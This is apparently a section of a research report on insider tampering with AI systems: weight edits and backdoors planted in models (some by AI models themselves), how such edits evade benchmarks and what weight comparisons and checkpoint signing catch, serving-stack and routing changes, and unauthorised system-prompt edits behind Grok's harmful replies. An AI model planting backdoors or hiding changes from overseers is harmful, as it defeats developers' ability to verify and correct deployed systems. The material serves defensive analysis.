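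Meng and colleagues tested edits for 2,000 false facts on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. Plain fine-tuning on the same facts cut that figure to 10.3%.

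The method changed one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model that had learned a new location for a landmark would not necessarily name the landmark when asked about the location. Human readers also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than that of a model edited by a cautious form of fine-tuning.

In *PoisonGPT*, a public demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not disclose the false fact.

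The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen concerns toxic language and there was no reason for a false fact about the moon landing to affect it. Huynh and Hardouin also claimed that the model answered accurately on everything except the target, which goes further than Meng and colleagues' results for the same model and method. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for tracing where models come from. Still, the demonstration supports the modest conclusion that a release check made up of broad benchmarks can easily miss one false fact.

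*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of editing from facts to backdoors. In GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, the trigger worked in nearly every test, and the paper reports that ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. Some of those scores could not have fallen much, because they were already close to chance. GPT-2 XL judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 57.8% of the time both before and after the edit, when guessing would get about half right. The result for GPT-J with a few worked examples in the prompt is more convincing, because its accuracy started at 92.7% and fell only to 92.6%. Further training on clean data for the same task did not reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked in 85% to 100% of tests.

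### AI models as editors

Those methods required someone who understood the mathematics. By 2026, researchers were giving general-purpose AI models access to another model's weights and asking them to work out what to change. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which an AI model raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. It also cautions that an AI model may find such an edit by searching rather than by understanding the network. If developers adopt this kind of repair, direct edits could become routine before a release, and a colleague who noticed one would have less reason to object.

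Wang and colleagues asked five AI models to plant backdoors in three small networks. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three. It changed 0.02% of the weights in a Qwen model trained to sort news articles. The trigger worked in all 1,710 tests, while accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. A comparable model trained on poisoned data was slightly less accurate, at 94.0%.

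In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to edit three open models with up to 3 billion weights. The edits were meant to make the models label positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol followed the text. Across 18 sessions, this worked 99.2% of the time on average for the type of review used in editing and 97.6% for another type. General capability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. One edit changed only 6,144 weights.

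Liu and colleagues conclude that leaderboards and overall accuracy miss these edits. They did find side effects when they tested symbols and positions close to the real trigger and counted errors on positive and negative reviews separately. The worst increase in errors averaged 3.7 percentage points for the type of review used in editing and 6.5 for the other type. Overall accuracy hid this because the two kinds of error could cancel out. But a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had to guess which nearby inputs to try.

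Given these experiments, a lack of technical skill is less likely to stop an insider, though they still need permission to write to the file. All the models were small, and the backdoors controlled simple labels. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that direct edits did not generalise across different wordings of a prompt. A political slant or a secret loyalty has to work across many wordings, so direct editing currently looks better suited to planting a false fact or a simple backdoor. An insider who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would probably have to train a substitute checkpoint.

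### Does an edit leave clear signs?

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct tampering with weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they think such tampering is relatively easy to detect. They give two examples. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the zeros are easy to find. Adding random noise raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and the increase is obvious when compared with the values recorded during training.

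They are right about both, but pruning and noise are crude ways to damage a model. A targeted edit need not leave a suspicious number of zeros and may barely affect the loss. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' predictions differ, was 0.000015. If the original model's predictions are taken as correct, this is also the average rise in loss, which is too small to notice on a loss curve. When Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice with the same settings but different random seeds, the divergence between the two resulting models was 0.057, nearly 4,000 times as large.

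The Phi-2 edit had unusually few side effects. An edited Llama model with about 3 billion weights matched its original on only 87% of next tokens, and an edited Phi-4-mini on only 80%. Ordinary tests might well reveal differences that large. Eight prompts are also very few. But the Phi-2 edit is enough to show that Banerjee and Aarne's two examples don't cover targeted changes.

Their conclusion could still be right for a different reason, which is that the developer has the original weights. When Tanveer subtracted them from the edited Phi-2 weights, the largest outlier was 226 standard deviations from the mean. In a separate comparison using Llama models, the largest outlier was 20.4 standard deviations for a direct edit, 14.6 for a poisoned fine-tune and 14.1 for a harmless fine-tune, and the detector flagged all three. So a comparison can't show whether anyone meant harm, but it can show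 that the weights have changed, which is enough at a step where nobody should have changed them.

Detection is much less reliable without the original model for comparison. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without a reference copy, correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, even though Tanveer had refined its rules on models from the same set. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports perfect detection of five backdoored models from weight differences. The same method was perfect on only two when it used the finished weights alone, and no better than chance on one.

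Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, had more success without the original weights. They identified the false answer planted by a ROME edit from the edited matrix alone, with 87% to over 99% accuracy depending on the model. They could restore the original answer up to 94% of the time in GPT-2 XL, but only about 63% of the time in a newer Qwen model. Their system learned to recognise planted answers from 600 edits made with the same method, but a real investigator may not know which method an insider used.

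Other work looks for traces of the editing itself. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) compares rescaling and re-rounding weights to saving a JPEG image twice at different settings, which leaves a regular pattern in the numbers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes ranking every token by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it, which might point to a trigger without running the model. This method again requires a trusted copy for comparison.

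Banerjee and Aarne's ranking is therefore reasonable for a developer that keeps a protected copy of the weights and compares the checkpoint against it after every step, but not for one that relies on loss curves and benchmarks.

### Signing each step

Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about model swaps. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their provenance (the record of where they came from) at each stage of development. These checks would also catch a direct edit, because they detect any change to the file.

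An insider who can replace the model may also be able to replace its stored hash. A digital signature addresses this. The signer uses a private key to create a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An insider without the private key can still alter the file, but can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project for signing AI models. It argues that signing matters because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the project's software in April 2025. The software handles models of any size and format, and the signer can use an ordinary pair of keys, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. OpenSSF later published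 the signature format as a standard, and its *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle had integrated it. Both are platforms for sharing models, so their adoption of the standard is weak evidence of how AI companies protect checkpoints internally.

A signature on the final file would not show what happened in the earlier steps, but a developer can document them with a signed record for every transformation. For a merge, the record would contain the hashes of the input models, the version of the merging program, its settings, and the hash of the output. The next step would accept only a file with that output hash, so a model swapped in between the two steps would be rejected. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, similarly aims for tamper-proof records about models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and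 Machine Learning* adapts a system for detecting tampering with media files to datasets, software and models.

A signed record can't prove that the merging program did only what it was supposed to do. To check that, a colleague can repeat the step on a separate machine and compare the results. Huynh and Hardouin point out that random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get identical weights from a repeated training run. But merging and conversion are much simpler calculations, and K2-Horizon's merge took only minutes, so repeating them should usually be feasible.

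If the two results differ slightly because of rounding, the colleague should look at the largest differences as well as the average. Suppose rounding changes each weight by about one unit, and an edit changes 0.0002% of them by 100 units. The edit raises the average difference by only about 0.02%, but it makes the largest difference about 100 times what rounding alone would produce.

### What a valid signature proves

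A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed exactly these bytes. If the company signs only models it has approved, its signature also proves that it approved them. The person checking has to know whose signature to expect, because the makers of PoisonGPT could have validly signed their upload under the lookalike name EleuterAI. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the claimed identity as well as the model and the signature.

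A signature does not prove that nobody tampered with the training. If someone reversed preference labels or weakened a grader, the resulting checkpoint will pass every later signature check, because nobody has altered it since training. *Position*, a paper on the supply chain for open models, lists replaced models and poisoned training data as separate risks, and signing the finished file addresses only replacement.

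Signing also offers no protection before the first signature. If an engineer signs the checkpoint a day after training ends, an insider has a day to replace it. The training system should therefore sign each checkpoint as soon as it writes the file. An insider who can make that system sign a substitute will still get a valid signature, so the company also needs strict rules about who can sign. Even then, a signature on the stored file can't prove which weights the servers have loaded.

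## Changing the serving stack without touching prompt or weights

Even when the servers use the approved weights and system prompt, users may get different behaviour, because a good deal of other software helps turn weights into a reply. Providers change this software constantly, and some changes have accidentally made models worse for weeks.

### What happens to a request

After routing and any filtering, the serving stack adds retrieved documents and results from tools such as web search. It arranges everything in a chat template, the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. It may reuse stored calculations from earlier in the conversation to save time.

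The model then computes a score for every possible next token, and the software samples from the resulting probabilities. The scores depend partly on numerical precision and on any adapter. They also change if the software adds a vector to the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. For reasoning models, another setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

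The last column of this table is an inference from the work involved.

| Component | What a change could do | Probable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Request routing | Send some messages to a different model | Inference engineers and product staff |
| Numerical precision | Alter close choices between tokens | Inference engineers |
| Sampling settings | Make replies more random or more predictable | Inference engineers |
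| Token masks | Prevent the model from using certain words or formats | Inference engineers |
| Adapters | Add almost any behaviour that fine-tuning can teach | Researchers train them, inference engineers load them |
| Activation vectors | Strengthen or weaken a topic or tendency | Interpretability researchers and inference engineers |
| Input and output filters | Block, allow or redirect particular requests | Safety teams |
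| Chat templates | Confuse the model about who wrote what | Post-training researchers and inference engineers |
| Retrieval and tool results | Change the facts the model works from | Product engineers |
| Caches | Drop or mix up earlier parts of a conversation | Inference and product engineers |
| Default reasoning effort | Make answers more or less careful | Product staff |

Changing any of these components would leave the hash of the stored weights the same. This includes changing the precision of the chips' arithmetic, but converting the stored weights to a coarser format would change the hash. An adapter is a separate file with its own hash, which can reveal a change only if someone checks it.

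Sampling is a good example of how much the surrounding software controls. If the model gives token i the score z, the usual formula for its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature (T) from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. The software can also adjust a single token's score. Adding 2 to the score multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, so a token with a 10% probability rises to 45%. A mask reduces a token's probability to zero. Developers use masks for ordinary purposes, such as forcing a reply into a format that another program can read.

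### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

The best public evidence about serving changes comes from accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that gave some users worse answers from Claude in August and early September of that year.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

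About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The router also tended to keep a user on the same server for follow-up messages, so some people were affected much more than others. Anthropic had described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests only as "a small percentage" in status notes that Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, summarised on 9 September. That was accurate for most of the period, but it gave users little idea of how many of them were affected.

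The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

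The third bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. The 16-bit format rounds both 0.4010 and 0.4005 to about 0.4004, so they become equal, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. When parts of the calculation used different formats, their results could differ on which token was most probable, and the top token was sometimes dropped altogether.

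Anthropic had noticed one form of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the underlying precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

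The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault also depended on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September, then did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

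A colleague reviewing the rewritten code would probably have approved it, because it fixed a real bug and removed a patch that seemed obsolete.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and tries each change on a small group before releasing it widely. It says the evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also admits to relying too much on noisy evaluations.

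Noise can easily hide a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% of them right, and the fault spoils half of the correct answers it touches. If it touches 0.8% of requests, the score falls by about 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.3 points. If it touches 16%, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions pass through the faulty router during the affected hours. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

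Privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported as feedback, so engineers often couldn't read the faulty replies. A developer worried about insiders has good reason to keep those limits, but they make the developer rely more on users to complain and attach an example.

The complaints were hard to interpret because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

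### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three changes between March and April 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), none of them affected the weights or the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. A check of the weights would therefore not have detected any of the changes.

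On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program, so it was not covert. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

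A default like this can determine whether users get the system described in the published test results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says the company ran its evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it calls the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. A developer that approves a model at one effort level and serves it at another is not serving the version it approved, even though every file is the same.

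The second change, on 26 March, affected the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To save users money, engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug caused the software to delete it again at every later turn. The model worked with less and less record of its own decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

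This bug went unnoticed through several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that only staff received, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Afterwards it gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. AI review may catch more of these faults as models improve, although one bug is weak evidence.

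The third change was a line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed on 20 April.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and nothing in either account suggests sabotage. But Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it changed the reasoning effort, and it now considers that a mistake. As with reward weights, an insider could pass off a harmful change as routine tuning, in this case to improve speed or cut costs.

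### When a different model answers

Routing can replace the whole model for some users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switcher to choose between faster models and ones that reason for longer. Chief executive Sam Altman said that on launch day the switcher failed for "a chunk of the day", and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT then began to show which model had written an answer when the user hovered over a button.

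OpenAI then announced a more contentious kind of switching in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025). The company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with a user in acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

Late that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from another model. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, reports that technical data from the service revealed an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" on 27 September. According to The Decoder, the analysis found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to this model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Nobody has reviewed the analysis formally, though other users reported similar results.

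Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing such a system. It switched models one message at a time and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the switching off and that many paying customers were angry about it. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), reproduces a later explanation from the company that some rerouted replies carry the note "Used GPT-5".

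OpenAI had approved this routing and announced part of it in advance, so it was not a covert insider change, but it is still useful evidence of how readily users notice a switch. They recognised this one within weeks of the announcement, partly because many knew GPT-4o's manner very well and were looking out for changes. Users would presumably be less likely to notice a switch between two models with a similar manner.

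Users caught another switch in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for suspicious hacking activity and reroute risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. It says that API logs show which model responded, and that OpenAI was still adding notices to its products. The Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes how, on 12 February, a user found that replies had become slower and felt different, switched on detailed logs, and saw GPT-5.2 named as the responding model.

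Both discoveries depended on a model name supplied by OpenAI's own systems. An insider who could alter the router might also be able to alter the name it reports, so the name is better evidence of an honest company's routing policy than of what an insider has done. To detect an insider's changes, the developer needs a record made by the servers that ran the model and kept separately from the router.

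Routing policy can also change which model very large groups of users get. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing harder questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The company disclosed this in its release notes, but few of the affected users probably read them.

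### Steering through activations

Routing requires a second model, but in May 2024 Anthropic showed that it could change a single model's behaviour without retraining it or giving it new instructions. Its researchers had found patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which they call features, that correspond to particular concepts. One became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. *Golden Gate Claude* describes how they strengthened this feature and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours.

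The model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably answer that it looked like the bridge.

In its simplest form, this kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at one point in the network:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction that represents the concept, and α sets the strength. The weights that process h′ are unchanged, so the model responds as though the text had contained more of the concept. Setting α back to zero removes the effect. A vector typically holds a few thousand numbers, compared with the millions often found in an adapter.

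Anthropic announced the demonstration, users had to click a bridge icon to take part, and the behaviour was very obvious. The demonstration therefore shows that changing activations can redirect a commercial model, but it is not evidence that an insider could install a subtle political slant this way without anyone noticing. A weaker change might be harder to spot, but it might also do very little. Anthropic says the same technique works on features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity and deception, so an insider who had the vector and permission to load it might be able to weaken a safety behaviour.

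### Finding the cause and reversing it

OpenAI also investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. Users reported problems around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but staff saw nothing wrong in their own use or in the main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) is the Codex team's account of the investigation.

The team found no single large fault, but it did find a bug in constrained sampling, which uses token masks to keep output in a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse in evaluations. Engineers compared the exact tokens that different versions of the software had sent to the model over several months. They found two extra line breaks around the tool description and concluded that these did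 not affect performance. Small formatting changes sometimes matter a great deal, as with the Llama model that broke down without its opening marker, so a developer has to test each one.

To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing another 80. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of software on or off, often for only some users. Flags help engineers test changes safely, but with so many of them, two people using the same product on the same day may be using quite different systems. An insider's change could be hard to spot among all these settings.

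Both companies also discovered that their staff were a poor sample of their users, because an employee on a non-public version could use the product all day without encountering a fault that customers had. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public set-up during the investigation, and Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Even a determined search can miss a regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), an outside developer's own account, traces one in Codex to a version released on 1 October 2025. It was still there when OpenAI published the findings of its search on 31 October. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and the fix is dated the following day, 100 days after the faulty release. He could find the cause because OpenAI publishes the code of the program that runs on users' machines, but outsiders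 have no such access to the servers.

Investigators inside a company have better records. Anthropic could date the deployment behind each of its faults, and Tibo reports that OpenAI's improved feedback system could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. For a suspected insider change, the records also need to show the router's decision, the active flags, the sampling settings, any adapter or vector, and who last changed them. Statistical tests of the running model can help show that something is wrong, but they can't identify who did it.

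Once engineers know the cause, they can usually undo the change without retraining, by restoring a setting or an earlier version of the code. The fix may still take time to reach everyone. Anthropic's routing fix was ready on 4 September 2025, but its rollout was not complete until 16 September on Google's cloud platform and 18 September on Amazon's. An insider can also restore the original setting before anyone investigates, and the configuration log may then be the only evidence left.

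## System prompts

The system prompt is the run-time setting that an insider could change with the least technical skill, because it is ordinary text. The best-documented unauthorised changes to a commercial chatbot are prompt edits. They happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users in public on the social network X.

### From a text file to every conversation

Engineers usually keep the prompt as a template. When someone sends a message, the serving software fills in details such as the date and the available tools, then passes the prompt and the conversation to the model. The probability of a reply then depends on three things:

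P(reply | system prompt, conversation, weights)

Editing the system prompt does not change the model's weights, so it requires no training run. The edit works because post-training has already taught the model to follow system prompt instructions.

The software sends the system prompt with every request, so a new version can affect the next message, even halfway through a conversation. Restoring the old text removes any new instruction just as quickly. But replies the model has already written stay in the conversation and may influence later answers until the user starts a new conversation.

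Developers value the speed of prompt edits, and OpenAI used one as its first correction for GPT-4o's flattery. These edits accumulate. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a 17,000-word prompt for Claude with many "hotfixes", short passages added to correct problems found after release. Reading it all at 240 words a minute would take more than an hour, so a reviewer would probably read only the lines that changed.

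### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

About a week after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked it to print the instructions it followed when deciding who spread the most disinformation on X. According to eWeek, the instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the change to an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Babuschkin said that the employee made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. He concluded that "the system is working as it should", because users had been able to see the prompt. The visible prompt did help users detect the change, but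 nothing had stopped the employee from making it alone.

Removing the line may not have brought back the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further fine-tuning. Ordinary model updates or different search results could also explain the change, and outsiders could not tell which was the cause.

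### May 2025: the 3:15 a.m. edit

On 14 May, Grok began inserting the discredited claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that drew such replies, including ones about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

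xAI did not answer reporters for more than a day. Its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that automated systems missed.

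xAI's statement did not name anyone or explain how the edit got past review. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its instructions were to accept "white genocide" as real, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Such an instruction would fit the behaviour, but a chatbot can invent a plausible instruction to explain its own replies, and xAI's statement did not confirm the wording.

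Many outsiders doubted that a rogue employee was responsible. Platformer noted that Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa and did so again the day after the incident. This is weak evidence about who made the edit, because Musk's interest in the subject was well known and an employee who wanted to please or embarrass him could have chosen the same topic. xAI's access logs might settle the question, but the company has an obvious interest in what they show, and its statement gave outsiders nothing they could check.

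The edit may also have affected Grok's replies on an unrelated subject. On 15 May, Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust and suggested that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same unauthorised change. The altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may have applied this instruction more widely than its writer intended. If so, part of the altered prompt was probably still in use after the most conspicuous replies had stopped.

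### July 2025: the antisemitic replies

Two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". People first suspected an edit that xAI had made openly a day or two earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI's new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

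xAI's own investigation blamed different text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated a code path "upstream" of the Grok bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives the request. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, according to the statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that the update was active for 16 hours.

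To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing how the answers changed. It identified three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to go along with hateful posts earlier in the thread.

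None of the three lines is an explicit instruction to be antisemitic, and a reviewer might have approved each as a style instruction. The fault appeared only when Grok applied them to hostile threads, so reviewers have to test an edited prompt on the kinds of conversation it will be used in, as well as read it.

The explanation is plausible and consistent with xAI's decision on 15 July to reinstate an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. That would have been reckless if xAI believed that instruction was to blame. But a prompt is unlikely to be the whole cause. Willison (2025), in *10 posts tagged “xai”*, quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argues that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If he is right, weaker safety training had left Grok unusually sensitive to its prompt.

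xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, and nothing suggests that anyone brought back the old instructions on purpose. For a defender, the worrying part is that nobody had to write a new prompt. A colleague reviewing the update would have seen a change to software, and might not have realised that it would switch on old text stored somewhere else.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out the day after the antisemitic replies. When answering some political questions, it searched for Musk's views. In Willison's example, it searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

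Users could see Grok's searches but not what caused them. The cause could have been a line in the prompt, fine-tuning examples, a reward for agreeing with Musk, or the model's own reasoning. xAI favoured the last explanation. It said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that because xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to give independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

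Correcting a behaviour by adding a line to the system prompt does not prove that the prompt caused the behaviour. The new line could be overriding a preference in the weights, which might return if someone deleted the line.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses this episode as an example of a deployed model consulting one person's views. The example is reasonable as a warning, but it is poor evidence of a deliberate loyalty because Grok showed users what it was searching for. A model that had learned Musk's opinions during training would not need to search for them, so users would not see any such searches.

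In the same week, faulty prompt instructions continued to affect Grok after xAI had withdrawn them, because their results were now on the web. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" jokes and gave that as its name. xAI stopped this with another prompt edit, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

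xAI did publish its prompts, but the published file soon proved incomplete. Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Less than two months after promising that the public could review every change, xAI was running instructions that the public had never seen. Willison blamed a manual publishing process and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

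In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4. xAI may have stopped soon afterwards. In late May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on the tracking site SourcePulse listed the last change to xAI's prompt repository as six months earlier. The page is third-party evidence, and xAI might publish prompts elsewhere. But by April 2026, users had collected what appeared to be prompts for Grok 4.2, which was not on the Institute's list. It seems unlikely that xAI went half a year without editing Grok's prompts while actively developing it.

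The promise of round-the-clock monitoring is harder to judge. The July fault ran for 16 hours, compared with a few hours for the most obvious behaviour in May, so the new team can't have made much difference by then. Part of the delay was probably because the update went live at 11 p.m., but night is when such a team should be most useful. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the faulty update would have ended at about 3 p.m.

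Outsiders can't check the stricter review. Neither the statement about July nor the published prompts show who approved the update. In February 2026, former employees complained that xAI neglected safety, and one called safety a dead area of the company, according to the Greek site Liberal.gr. These remarks were anonymous and about safety in general, so they are weak evidence of how the company reviews its prompts.

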